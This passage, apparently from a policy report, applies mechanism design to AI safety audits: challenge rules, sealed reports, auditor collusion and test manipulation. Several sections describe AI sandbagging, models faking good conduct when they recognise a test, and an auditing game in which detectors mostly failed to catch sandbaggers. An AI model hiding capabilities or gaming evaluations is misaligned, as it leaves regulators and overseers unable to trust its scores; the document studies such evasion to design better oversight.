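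This method has trouble with a developer that wants approval whether or not its model is safe, since the regulator can learn nothing from its choices. The regulator would have to make approval of an unsafe model costly to the developer. After a challenge, it could offer approval on condition that the developer pays $200 million if the model causes a specified harm within a year. Suppose approval is worth $90 million to the developer, and the chance of that harm is 1% for a safe model and 60% for an unsafe one. The offer is then worth $88 million to a developer with a safe model and −$30 million to one with an unsafe model, so only the developer with the safe model would accept. But the offer covers only harms that appear quickly and that the developer can afford to pay for, which rules out the worst catastrophes.

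Moore and Repullo show that a designer can implement almost any rule in at most three stages if there is money, or some other divisible good that everyone wants. In a version with payments, it is enough for each participant's preferences to be known to one other participant. They admit that their most general constructions show "what is possible, not what is realistic", but the version with payments is fairly simple.

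*Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022) proposes an even simpler method for two parties who know each other's preferences. One party sets a price for each possible outcome, with the prices adding up to zero, and the other picks an outcome and pays its price. In equilibrium, the outcome maximises the two parties' combined benefit. But when used for release decisions, the method can reward a developer for building a dangerous model. Suppose an unsafe model is worth $90 million to its developer and would do $100 million of harm to the public, represented by an agency. The agency would set a price of about $45 million for approval and about −$45 million for refusal. The developer would choose refusal and receive about $45 million from the agency.

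### Two honest readings that disagree

In practice, neither party is certain. Suppose that half of all models are unsafe, and that the developer and the evaluator each run a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. The developer reports "safe", but the evaluator's test came out "unsafe". If the evaluator trusts the developer to report what it saw, it has two equally good tests pointing in opposite directions. The probability that the model is unsafe is then

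(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

At that probability, a challenge loses the evaluator $2.5 million on average, so it keeps quiet. It would have to be more than 60% sure for a challenge to be worthwhile. A developer whose own test came out "unsafe" can work this out, and will report "safe" because nobody will object. The evaluator's trust makes lying profitable, so the developer won't stay honest for long if the evaluator keeps trusting its reports.

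More accurate tests don't solve the problem. If both tests are right 99% of the time, a disagreement still leaves the evaluator's estimate at 50%. Disagreements become rarer, but a developer that has seen "unsafe" cares only about what the evaluator will do in that case. A better-informed developer makes the problem worse. If its test is 99% accurate and the evaluator's is 90% accurate, the evaluator's estimate falls to about 8%.

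Having a reliable full check in reserve limits the damage. If every developer lied, an evaluator whose test result was "unsafe" would be 90% sure that the model was unsafe and would challenge the report. The two sides settle at a point where developers that have seen an "unsafe" result lie about 6% of the time, and evaluators challenge about 79% of the "safe" reports that contradict their own test. The regulator then pays for full checks on 9% of all models and approves unsafe ones in 2.2% of cases.

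Raising the reward for a successful challenge from $10 million to $20 million can restore honesty, because the evaluator then challenges even with a 50% chance of success, and the developer no longer gains by lying. The regulator still has to check 9% of models, half of which turn out to be safe. An honest developer whose test said "safe" also has a 9% chance of paying $50 million for its test's mistake. Against the better-informed developer, though, an evaluator would challenge only if the reward were at least about $165 million.

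### Maskin monotonicity and the fragility theorem

Moore and Repullo's version without an inspector can fail much more badly. Aghion and colleagues let the buyer and the seller make very rare errors about the good's value. In one variant, when the two disagree, the low value is almost certainly the true one. Suppose the buyer always declares "low" and the seller never challenges. The buyer could then take an unexpected challenge as a sign that the seller had seen a low value. The buyer would conclude that the good is worth only 10 and decline the offer, since accepting would leave the buyer with −5 and declining with −4. A seller who had seen a high value would therefore get about −2 by challenging, compared with 10 by staying silent. So the seller stays silent, and the buyer keeps paying 10 for goods worth 14. Even the smallest chance of error lets the buyer draw that conclusion, which would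 be impossible if the buyer knew the value for certain.

Aghion and colleagues prove that this weakness extends to every sequential mechanism for a large class of rules, those that are not Maskin monotonic. A rule is Maskin monotonic if its choice stays the same whenever circumstances change without lowering that choice in anyone's ranking. In Moore and Repullo's example, every household is willing to pay 1 towards a planned bridge, and then one household becomes willing to pay 100. Building the bridge with the original contributions has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic rule must keep both the bridge and those contributions. Any rule that charges people according to how much they benefit therefore fails the condition.

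The rule "approve safe models and refuse unsafe ones" also fails monotonicity if the developer always wants approval and the evaluator doesn't care either way. Neither party ranks approval lower when the model is unsafe than when it is safe, so a monotonic rule that approves the safe model must also approve the unsafe one.

According to the theorem, any sequential mechanism that implements a non-monotonic rule when everyone knows the truth also has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small errors. In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and a bad equilibrium leads to the wrong outcome. The theorem does not show that people will end up in the bad equilibrium, or that every kind of error creates one.

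*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that the theorem allows too many kinds of error, because people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does. That is reasonable for a buyer's tastes, but the hidden fact in an audit is a model's behaviour, not a preference. The developer probably does know that behaviour best, but better information on one side doesn't guarantee honest reporting. Aghion and colleagues show that honest reporting can break down precisely because the buyer is much better informed and the seller defers to the buyer's report.

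The theorem does not apply if the regulator ensures that someone ranks approval lower when the model is unsafe. The regulator could use an evaluator that cares about the harm. It could also add an inspector, which Moore and Repullo's mechanism does without, and make the evaluator's payment depend on the result of a full check. The evaluator would then prefer to challenge the developer's report if the model is unsafe and to stay silent if it is safe, which is why the $90 million example has no equilibrium in which developers always lie and evaluators never object. Aghion and colleagues find that, under slightly stronger conditions, mechanisms for monotonic rules can withstand small errors.

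### When finding out costs money

Testing is expensive, and a party that can profit from a guess may not bother to test. In *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, Pei and Strulovici (2021) study two parties who must each incur a cost to learn the truth, and a planner who isn't certain of their costs or biases. Their example is a criminal case with two investigators, but the parties could also be two evaluators testing the same model.

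The obvious scheme pays both parties a reward when their reports match and nothing when they differ. Suppose a test costs $1 million and 5% of models are unsafe. A party that expects the other to test and report honestly can skip its own test, say "safe", and match 95% of the time. Testing would raise its chance of a match by only 5 percentage points, which is worth $1 million only if the reward is more than $20 million.

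A tiny chance of bias can also make this scheme collapse. One investigator might be the defendant's friend, who always says "innocent". If the second investigator gets a hint of this and thinks it more likely than not, they say "innocent" to match. Even if the first investigator is unbiased, they may suspect that the second has had such a hint, and so say "innocent" too. The same reasoning applies at each further level of suspicion, until nobody reports guilt.

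Pei and Strulovici stop this by treating the two verdicts differently. The court acquits unless both investigators say "guilty", and matching reports of guilt earn more than matching reports of innocence. Suspicion that an investigator is the defendant's friend now spreads only a short way, because each investigator who responds by saying "innocent" gives up the larger reward. An investigator who wants a conviction can't secure one alone, and so gains nothing by accusing an innocent defendant if the other investigator is honest. A biased investigator who finds the inquiry too expensive might still say "guilty" without investigating, so Pei and Strulovici add a third message that has the same effect on the verdict as "guilty" but different payments. This keeps the uninformed reports from corrupting the others.

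The scheme guarantees one equilibrium in which the decision is nearly always right, if the planner's assumptions about the parties are very likely to be correct. Novikov (2026), in the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, calls this partial implementation. Full implementation would require every equilibrium to give the right result. The difference is serious here because there is another equilibrium in which both parties say "safe" without testing anything and collect their matching rewards. Pei and Strulovici prove that no mechanism can rule out this kind of equilibrium if the parties don't care whether the decision fits the facts, or if learning the facts costs too much. They find an exception when a party cares about the truth in the right way, in which case the planner can rely on that party alone. Novikov describes a practice in Russian control theory of judging a mechanism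 by its worst equilibrium when the planner can't count on goodwill, and a safety regulator would be wise to do the same.

Random full checks could discourage reports made without testing, but this would be expensive. If 5% of models are unsafe and the regulator checks one in ten, a report of "safe" made without testing would be caught once in 200 times on average. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make a $1 million test worthwhile.

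Pei and Strulovici's scheme has two other drawbacks for AI. First, when testing costs have no known upper limit, the default decision has to be the one that suits the most likely case. If most models are safe, the regulator would have to approve a model unless both parties reported danger. Second, in the version with the third message, all rewards must be nearly equal, so each party would collect more than $20 million for almost any pair of matching reports, compared with the $5 million cost of a full check. An entry fee could recover some of the money, but few evaluators could afford one.

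### Buyers and sellers in the laboratory

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) had people trade under Moore and Repullo's rules. Both sides knew exactly what the good was worth in one setting and were slightly uncertain in the other. Even with exact knowledge, people reported dishonestly in a substantial number of cases. Many buyers believed that lying would earn them more, and a substantial share of the lies came from people who doubted that their partners would act rationally. Under slight uncertainty, lies became significantly more frequent and more persistent.

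The example with values of 14 and 10 shows how little doubt this takes. A buyer who lies about a high value gains 4 if the seller doesn't challenge and loses 1 if the seller does, so the buyer expects to gain by lying unless the chance of a challenge is at least 80%. A seller who challenges gets 15 if the buyer accepts the offer and −2 if the buyer declines, but gets a certain 10 by staying silent. A 30% chance that the buyer will decline is enough to deter the seller from challenging.

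A buyer caught lying may well decline out of anger. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke retaliation against people who make legitimate challenges. In the same example, the buyer loses only 1 by declining, while the seller loses 17. Sellers who expect retaliation have reason not to challenge, which gives buyers reason to lie. Fehr and colleagues could explain the behaviour by adding a preference for repaying kindness and hostility to the theory, and they used this to design a more robust mechanism with high rates of honesty. In an audit with full verification, the developer can't retaliate in this way because the result of the check doesn't depend on its choice, though it can still refuse the evaluator access to its next model.

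In 2023, Chen, Holden, Kunimoto, Sun and Wilkening tried a design in which the two parties report at the same time, and it did better in the laboratory. Echenique and Núñez describe the underlying theory as a two-stage mechanism that uses chance and doesn't depend on the parties reaching an equilibrium.

Simultaneous reports also help when the two parties' tests conflict. This example uses the 90% tests again, with the original $10 million reward and $15 million penalty for the evaluator. Both parties file sealed reports, any disagreement triggers a full check, and the party that was wrong pays. An evaluator whose test result is "unsafe" must now file without seeing the developer's report. An honest developer will usually have filed "unsafe", so an evaluator that files "safe" to avoid a dispute loses about $12 million on average. Filing "unsafe" costs it only about $0.45 million on average,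 which a modest fee could cover. The table compares the three arrangements. Each figure is a share of all models.

| Arrangement | Full checks | Unsafe models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports first, $10 million reward | 9% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| Developer reports first, $20 million reward | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Both report at once, $10 million reward | 18% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

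Sealed reports double the number of checks, but they greatly reduce wrong refusals, and the evaluator remains honest even when the developer's test is 99% accurate. If unsafe models are rare, the regulator would need to lower the penalty for mistaken warnings and raise the developer's fine. When only 5% of models are unsafe, an evaluator that gets an "unsafe" result is only 32% sure that the model is unsafe, and at the current stakes it would file "safe".

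One successful design doesn't show which form is best. Echenique and Núñez cite experiments in which people played a simple sequential procedure much as theory predicts, but note that theory often predicts play poorly in simultaneous games with lotteries.

### Whether an AI audit meets the conditions

How much knowledge the two parties share depends on the claim. If the developer claims a score on a fixed test, an evaluator with the model, the test items and the harness can learn almost as much about that score as the developer. But a rerun is then fairly cheap, so the regulator has little need for an elaborate game to avoid one. Whether a model is dangerous is a broader question, and two honest parties can disagree about it even when they read the same transcripts, for example over whether to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success. The developer will also usually know the model better,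 so an evaluator that reports second is likely to defer to the developer.

A regulator with the right legal powers could collect a $50 million fine from a leading developer. It could not collect $15 million from most evaluators, since that is at least 25 times what Brundage and colleagues estimate a limited audit costs. But the evaluator's choice depends on the ratio of reward to penalty, so both can be smaller. If someone else pays for the check, a reward of $100,000 and a penalty of $150,000 give the same 60% threshold as the larger sums. The developer's fine can stay at $50 million.

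However, other incentives can easily outweigh small stakes. An evaluator may care far more about its access to the next model than about winning $100,000. A developer about to lose a $90 million approval and pay a $50 million fine could offer the evaluator up to $140 million for its silence, and none of these mechanisms would prevent such a deal. They all depend on the two parties having opposed interests, and AI evaluators' interests are at best partly opposed to those of the companies that give them access. An evaluator that sincerely worries about the harm is harder to buy off, which is a good reason to prefer one with a record of publishing unwelcome findings.

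Sealed reports are probably the easiest of these ideas to adopt. The developer and the evaluator would each file their results with the regulator before seeing the other's, and the regulator would investigate any disagreement. This costs very little, and even without fines it keeps the evaluator from adjusting its findings to fit the developer's. Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks, particularly if both parties used the same tests, because a model that misleads one may well mislead the other.

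## When the developer can hide or shape the test result

The challenge rule approves a model after a good result on the cheap test and pays for full verification only when a developer disputes a bad one. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's proof that no rule does better assumes that the developer can't influence the cheap test, that full verification uncovers whatever the developer knows, that the developer knows whether its own model is safe, and that it wants approval either way. Violating the first assumption does the most damage, and a company that sets up the test and reports the score can easily violate it.

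Companies in other industries have hidden or shaped test results. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists several cases. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch to a low-emission mode during the test. Some smartphones contain software that speeds them up during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, then rejected them after an update that HP had timed to take effect months later, so even a thorough inspection on the day of the update could have missed the change.

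### What a pass is worth

Suppose 80 out of 100 models are safe, and the cheap test passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Then 76 safe models and 2 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 97.4% chance of being safe. As before, approving a safe model gains $20 million, approving an unsafe one loses $100 million, and a full check costs $5 million. With these payoffs, the regulator should approve a model without a full check whenever its chance of being safe is at least 95.2%, so it approves all 78. Of the 22 models that fail, 4 are safe, and their developers challenge the result and win.

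Letting developers learn their scores before anyone else does no harm. They have no reason to dispute a pass, and they challenge a failure only if the model is safe. Of the 78 models that pass, 76 are still safe.

The result is different if developers can influence the score. Suppose that, of the 18 unsafe models that would have failed, developers get half to pass. Then 87 models pass and 76 of them, or 87.4%, are safe, which is well below the cutoff. The table compares the average value per model, in millions of dollars, when the regulator doesn't notice this influence and when it ignores the cheap test.

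| Rule | Honest results | Half of the failing unsafe models get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every pass, verify challenged failures | 13.8 | 4.8 |
| Ignore the test, verify every developer that claims its model is safe | 12.0 | 12.0 |

An unmanipulated cheap test is worth $1.8 million per model here, but a manipulated one that the regulator still trusts costs the regulator $7.2 million. A pass falls below the cutoff once manipulation lets through more than one in ten of the unsafe models that would otherwise fail.

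The developers won't challenge these nine bad approvals, so favourable results need random checks, while adverse results can be checked only when challenged. If approval is worth $90 million to the developer and the fine for manipulation is $450 million, deterrence requires checking one pass in six, assuming that a check always exposes manipulation. This costs about $0.65 million per model filed. The checks recover about half of that cost by also catching some of the unsafe models that passed by luck, and the average value is then about $13.5 million.

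Checking only some passes deters cheating only if the regulator can fine the developer. If the worst it can do is refuse approval, as in Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's model, a developer whose AI model would have failed has nothing to lose by cheating, so only a check on every pass will deter it. The regulator also needs evidence of manipulation before it imposes the fine, because an unsafe model can pass without any cheating, as 2 of the 11 that passed did.

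### Reporting only the good runs

A developer can do just as much damage without falsifying any records. Suppose every developer runs the cheap test eight times and reports a pass if any run passes. Nearly all safe models now pass, but so do 57% of unsafe ones, and a model with a reported pass has only an 87.5% chance of being safe. With three runs each, that chance is 93.7%, which is still below the cutoff.

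The same eight runs would be excellent evidence if the developer reported all of them. A rule that requires at least five passes out of eight would misjudge fewer than one in 2,000 safe models and fewer than one in 2,000 unsafe ones. These figures assume that errors in different runs are independent, but poor questions would cause the same error in every run. The auditor therefore needs to know how many runs there were as well as whether the reported one is genuine. The test software could log the start of every run in a record that the developer can't edit, and the auditor could compare this log with the developer's records of computing use.

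Selection can also act on the model itself, even when no one intends to deceive. A team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test may end up with one that behaves well only on that test. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to weed out fast replicators by measuring their replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly during those episodes and quickly at all other times.

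### If the other assumptions fail

A full check adds little if the trick that worked on the cheap test also works on it. In the example, it would then find only the two unsafe models that had passed by luck. Checking a pass would prevent about $2.3 million of harm on average and cost $5 million. Full verification therefore has to use a different kind of test, since a longer run of the same questions may waste money. If the full check exposes half of the manipulated models, the auditor has to check one pass in three instead of one in six.

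A developer may also not know that its model is unsafe, because a model can score below its real ability without anyone at the company planning or noticing it. A fine can't deter underperformance that the developer doesn't know about, though it does give the developer a reason to look for it. The developer's sincere belief that the model is harmless is also weak evidence, since the same low scores may have misled the developer.

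It is probably too pessimistic to assume that every developer wants approval whether or not its model is safe. Some companies would hold back a model they believed to be dangerous, out of conscience or for fear of lawsuits. That helps, but a pass remains meaningful only if at least nine in ten developers whose unsafe models fail the test refrain from manipulating the result, and the regulator can't tell which ones would.

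### A capability that a model can hide but not fake

As with elicitation, a success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build a theory of AI systems on this asymmetry in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. In their theory, a more capable system can pass for a less capable one, but not the reverse. They take the idea from Green and Laffont (1986), who studied agents that can make some false claims but not others.

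A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, so a regulator can trust a result that shows a dangerous capability and has another reason to focus its checks on results that don't. This holds only for test items the model didn't see in training, because a model that has seen the answers can score above its ability. It also doesn't hold for tests of good conduct, such as refusing harmful requests, because a model can fake good conduct during a test.

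Bergemann and colleagues work out what happens when a test score determines how much freedom an AI system gets. In their example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to spend on a task. The AI system knows the right number but always prefers to overspend by some amount *b*. The designer doesn't know the right number and can only set a cap. If *b* is known, the best cap is 1 − *b* or the system's maximum ability, whichever is lower.

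Suppose two systems are equally common. The stronger one can spend up to 1 and overspends by 0.3, while the weaker one can spend up to 0.9 and overspends by 0.1. The designer wants to cap the stronger system at 0.7 and the weaker at 0.9, but the stronger system can underperform on the test to get the looser cap. The best the designer can do is cap both at about 0.78, so the test doesn't help. If instead the stronger system is the one that overspends by only 0.1, the test works perfectly, because the weaker system can't fake the score that earns the looser cap.

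In general, a developer doesn't benefit from hiding a test result if a higher score never brings a tighter limit. But safety policies usually tighten limits as a dangerous capability rises. The test can still be useful under such a policy if the regulator has another way to make hiding difficult or expensive.

### When truthful reports are not enough

Economists usually simplify these problems with the revelation principle, which holds that if any set of rules achieves a goal, then so does some set under which everyone reports truthfully. The designer then only has to ask for the truth and make honest reporting each party's best choice. One-sided evidence complicates this in two ways.

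The regulator may also have to control what happens after the report. Suppose a developer gets the same restricted release whatever it reports, but is monitored closely if it reports a dangerous capability and only lightly if it reports none. It gains nothing by lying if it then keeps to the restrictions, and nothing by breaking them after honestly reporting a dangerous capability, because the monitoring would catch it. But it can gain by lying and then breaking the restrictions. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation, and they show that the revelation principle still holds if the rules make honesty and obedience together better for the developer than any such combination.

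The principle can fail when developers can hide a model's capability only up to a point. Suppose a developer can make a strong model test as medium and a medium model test as weak, but can't make a strong model test as weak. The regulator wants to release weak and medium models and hold back strong ones. If it releases every model that tests as medium or weak, strong models get through. If it releases only models that test as weak, developers can get medium models released by making them underperform slightly, but can't do the same for strong ones. The regulator gets the result it wants, but only through a rule that leads developers to misreport medium models.

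Green and Laffont's condition rules out cases like this by requiring that whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C. Bergemann and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that this condition holds. Where it doesn't, the practical answer is a safety margin: the regulator sets the threshold below the level it worries about, by as much as it thinks a model could hide.

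### Scores that determine future deployment

The more a score restricts deployment, the stronger the incentive to hold it down. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, a paper revised in October 2026, puts this in a formula. The strategic party in the model is the AI system, which prefers to be deployed and pays a cost for underperforming that grows with the square of the gap. If its true ability is *η*, the performance it shows is

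*η* − *δBων*,

or zero if that is negative. Here *B* is the value of future deployment, *δ* discounts it for delay, *ω* is the probability that the score reaches whoever decides on deployment, and *ν* is how much each point of score reduces the chance of deployment.

Suppose that *B* and *δ* are both 1 and *ν* is 0.5. A system with an ability of 0.8 performs at 0.8 if nobody uses the score, at 0.55 if the decision-maker sees the score half the time, and at 0.3 if the decision-maker always sees it. The test measures performance equally well in all three cases, but the score becomes a worse guide to ability the more often the decision-maker sees it.

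A regulator that knew all these quantities could add the missing 0.5 back, except for systems that show zero, which would all look alike. In reality, it would have to guess the quantities. Much of Tian's argument also applies to a developer, which gains from deployment too and can lower a dangerous-capability score by using a weaker harness or a smaller token budget. But the formula doesn't apply, because holding back has a downside for the AI system in the model, whereas a developer saves money by testing less thoroughly. Real policies also tend to have thresholds, so a developer just above one has the most to gain from a small reduction in its score.

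In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) model an agent that does 50 tasks, each scored for how dangerous its answer is. The agent is released only if its running total stays below a limit. Its preferred action scores 78 points on average. When the limit is 200, the agent switches almost at once to the safest action. When the limit is 1,000, it takes its preferred action for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then holds back.

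The order of the scores can contain information that the total doesn't, and Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test that uses this order to distinguish hidden ability from inability. A system or developer that knew about the test could presumably hold back more evenly across the tasks. Hiding the running total and shuffling the tasks would also make it harder to aim for a score just below the limit. Secrecy is useful here, although it added nothing when the developer had no influence over the score.

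### Looking for hidden ability

AI researchers call it sandbagging when a model scores below what it can really do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can detect it. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team supplied five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The other team saw the test results and had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

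In the first phase, the detectors had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They wrongly suspected all three honest models, and the only model they judged fit for deployment was a sandbagger. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

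Reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly misled the team, because the sandbaggers' wrong answers looked like a weaker model's honest mistakes and the honest models' harmless habits looked suspicious. Linear probes for deception correctly pointed to one sandbagger on many tests. But the harmless habits also triggered the probes, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

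Training worked better. Both sandbaggers recovered their full performance when the researchers trained each on a single correct worked answer from the test in question. Training on answers from other tests didn't help, and neither did training the models not to refuse. But the single worked answer also raised the scores of some honest models, so a rise in score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. The detectors also ran out of time before they could try it everywhere. Later analysis suggested that with more time they would have caught the second sandbagger and cleared another honest model, though some false alarms would have remained.

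An auditor on a limited budget can remove sandbagging more easily than detect it. Trying to detect it took 48 person-hours per model and mostly failed, while removing it takes a training run and one correct worked answer per test. To check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the auditor can train the model this way and use the higher score, without needing to know whether the model was hiding the capability. If an honest model's score also rises, the new score is still relevant because someone who obtained the model could train it the same way. A false alarm matters only if the regulator wants to punish someone for hiding a capability, and a higher score after training shouldn't be enough evidence for that.

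In the running example, training would have to undo at least 80% of the manipulation to bring a pass back above the cutoff. The experiment also didn't fully show how much work the method takes. Besides access to train the model, the auditor needs a correct answer for each test, so the work grows with the number of tests. The detectors got their worked answers from a stronger model, but an auditor checking the strongest model available would have to get them from human experts, and a hacking task might take an expert days.

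The evidence is also limited. It comes from a single team of detectors and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues deliberately built sandbagging into the models, which reasonably imitates what a dishonest developer would do. They warn that models that come to sandbag in other ways may be harder to restore.

### Making the developer stake money on the evidence

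A regulator could make manipulation unprofitable instead of trying to detect it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a developer pay a fee to enter the market and choose from a menu of licences. Each licence is a rule, fixed in advance, that uses test evidence to set how much the developer may earn, up to a maximum. The menu works if a developer with a non-compliant model cannot expect to recover the fee under any licence, while every developer with a compliant model can expect to earn more than the fee under at least one. Non-compliant developers then choose not to enter the market.

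Under the simplest licence, a developer pays a fee and gets approval if its model passes a test. In the running example, approval is worth $90 million and an unsafe model passes 10% of the time, so its developer expects to gain $9 million before the fee. A $10 million fee deters that developer, but not the developer of a safe model, who expects to gain $85.5 million. If manipulation raises an unsafe model's chance of passing to 55%, the fee has to be at least $49.5 million, which still leaves the safe model's developer about $36 million ahead. But if an unsafe model can pass as often as a safe one, no fee will deter only the unsafe model's developer. Like the deposit for a challenge, the fee should also be smaller for a developer with less to gain.

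However, the deposit applies only to developers that challenge a bad result. The manipulation occurs among developers that expect a good result, and the fee applies to them because it applies to everyone.

Singh and colleagues also describe a licence that works as a series of bets. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. The developer puts up $10 million. Each refusal multiplies the stake by 1.1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the model refuses exactly 90% of the time, the developer breaks even on average, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. After ten prompts, a developer whose model refuses 98% of the time has $21.6 million on average. With the 66% refusal rate that SecureBio measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, the average is about $0.6 million. A developer that is less sure of its model can choose smaller bets, so the burden of proof falls on the developer, which knows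 the model best.

Each model produces test results with certain probabilities. The paper's main theorem is that a working menu of this kind exists exactly when any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant and the set of non-compliant probability distributions includes its boundary. Mathematicians call such a set a credal set.

Many sensible requirements fail this condition. Suppose a model must refuse at least 75% of dangerous requests in biology and at least 75% in hacking. Model A refuses all the biology requests but only 60% of the hacking ones, and model B does the reverse, so neither complies. But a developer that sends each request to A or B at random has a service that refuses 80% in both fields, although it hasn't improved either model. The regulator could treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, but that would also exclude an honest developer whose single model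 refuses 80% in both. Or it could set a requirement for the average across the two fields, which satisfies the theorem but allows a strong result in one field to make up for a weak one in the other. Singh and colleagues point out that checklists in general have this problem, because a developer fails a checklist by failing any one item.

The proposal assumes that developers know how their models will perform and care about average profit. It also assumes that the test evidence fairly represents the model's behaviour. A developer whose model reliably refuses harmful requests only when it recognises a test would win every bet. The researchers have tried the licences only on bird photographs and simulated fairness data, not on frontier safety tests.

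### When the developer fixes only what the auditor tests

A developer that knows the audit plan can honestly improve its result without making the public any safer, by fixing only the problems the auditor will look at. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before acting. The auditor divides its capacity for follow-up investigations among categories of harm. It must also add random noise to its statistics to protect the privacy of people in the data, and a fixed privacy budget limits their overall accuracy. The developer then chooses its fixes to minimise the sum of the harm the audit is likely to expose and the cost of the fixes.

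In the paper's worked example, three categories each start with one unit of harm, and the public cares three times as much about the first as about either of the others. The weighted total before any fixes is therefore 5. The first two rows of the table are from the paper, and the other two apply its formulas to different plans.

| Audit plan | Harm left in the first category | Harm left in each of the others | Weighted total |
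|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to all three, announced | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4.19 |
| Most attention to the first, announced | 0.69 | 0.95 | 3.97 |
| All attention to the first, announced | 0.58 | 1.00 | 3.73 |
| All attention to one category, drawn by lottery after the fixes (chances of 60%, 20% and 20%) | 0.68 | 0.85 | 3.74 |

Giving more attention to the most important category reduces the weighted total, although the developer does less about the other two. Burnat and Davidson focus on a related measure that gives more weight to harm the audit can't observe well, and it falls by about 17% between the first two plans. By the formulas, ignoring the other two categories completely would be better still, but the developer would then do nothing about them, which a regulator could hardly accept if one of them were a weapons risk.

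The lottery does almost as well without abandoning any category. The auditor puts its resources into one thorough investigation, and the developer has to prepare for all three because it doesn't know which category will be drawn. This assumes that the developer responds to average exposure and can't make its fixes after the draw.

Burnat and Davidson also show that a developer's strategic response doesn't always make matters worse, and that dividing attention in proportion to harm isn't always best. In early tests on synthetic data, their method for improving a plan reduced their measure by 5–14% when all harms counted equally and by 20–44% when some counted more than others. These results depend on knowing how the developer weighs exposure against cost, which an auditor would have to estimate.

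Keeping the draw secret is probably easier than estimating the developer's costs well. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) recommends random or varied audits for a similar reason when checking training data for tampering. It warns that even a limited leak can give an adversary enough information to exploit a predictable pattern. An auditor can safely publish the lottery's odds as long as it makes the draw after the developer has handed over the final model.

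## Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

Secretly choosing at random what to audit achieves little if the auditor then skimps on the work or softens the findings. Careful testing is expensive, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a clean report came from careful work. An auditor that depends on fees wants the developer to hire it again, and even an unpaid one wants access to the next model. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

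### Side deals between auditor and developer

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gave this problem its standard form. It describes a worker who makes parts, an engineer who inspects a sample of them, and an owner who sees only the engineer's report. If the owner can observe every payment between the other two, she can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the owner can safely base the worker's pay on the report.

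Suppose instead that the worker and the engineer can make a secret deal. If a bad report costs the worker $100, he will pay up to $100 for a good one, and an engineer on a fixed wage has no reason to refuse. If the owner has no other information about quality, the engineer's reports are worthless and she is better off not hiring an engineer. He can still be of some use if she later sees something related to quality, such as returned parts, and makes his pay depend on it.

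Many proposals for AI auditing rely on a flat fee from a neutral source, which corresponds to the fixed wage in this example. A flat fee removes the auditor's incentive to please a paying client, but it doesn't stop them from accepting favours. Tirole expects most hidden payments to take forms other than money, and an AI developer can offer early access, free computing or a job. He also argues that long relationships make such deals easier to enforce, presumably because each side can return the other's favours later. He thinks this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and why governments keep independent, mobile corps of civil servants.

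A heavier penalty for the developer can make collusion harder to prevent, because a manager who faces a larger punishment will offer the auditor a larger bribe (Kofman and Lawarree 1993, *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*). In the earlier example, hiding an adverse finding was worth $140 million to a developer that faced a $50 million fine. A $450 million fine raises that to $540 million. Suppose a reviewer repeats one audit in five and always discovers what the auditor hid, so that the developer loses the approval and pays the fine. The developer would still offer up to 80% of those sums, or $112 million and $432 million. The auditor has only a one-in-five chance of being exposed, so it would refuse the largest offer only if exposure cost it at least $560 million under the smaller fine, or $2.2 billion under the larger one.

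No evaluation nonprofit has that much to lose. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (CNBC, 2026). If an auditor had $71 million at stake, the reviewer would have to repeat 66% of audits under the smaller fine and 88% under the larger one. These calculations overstate the danger because they leave out criminal law and any motive other than money. But they do show that a regulator can't rely on raising the fine and checking less often unless it trusts whoever does the checking. Kofman and Lawarree find that maximum deterrence isn't the best policy even if punishment is unlimited, although auditors are useful only when the manager has a lot to lose.

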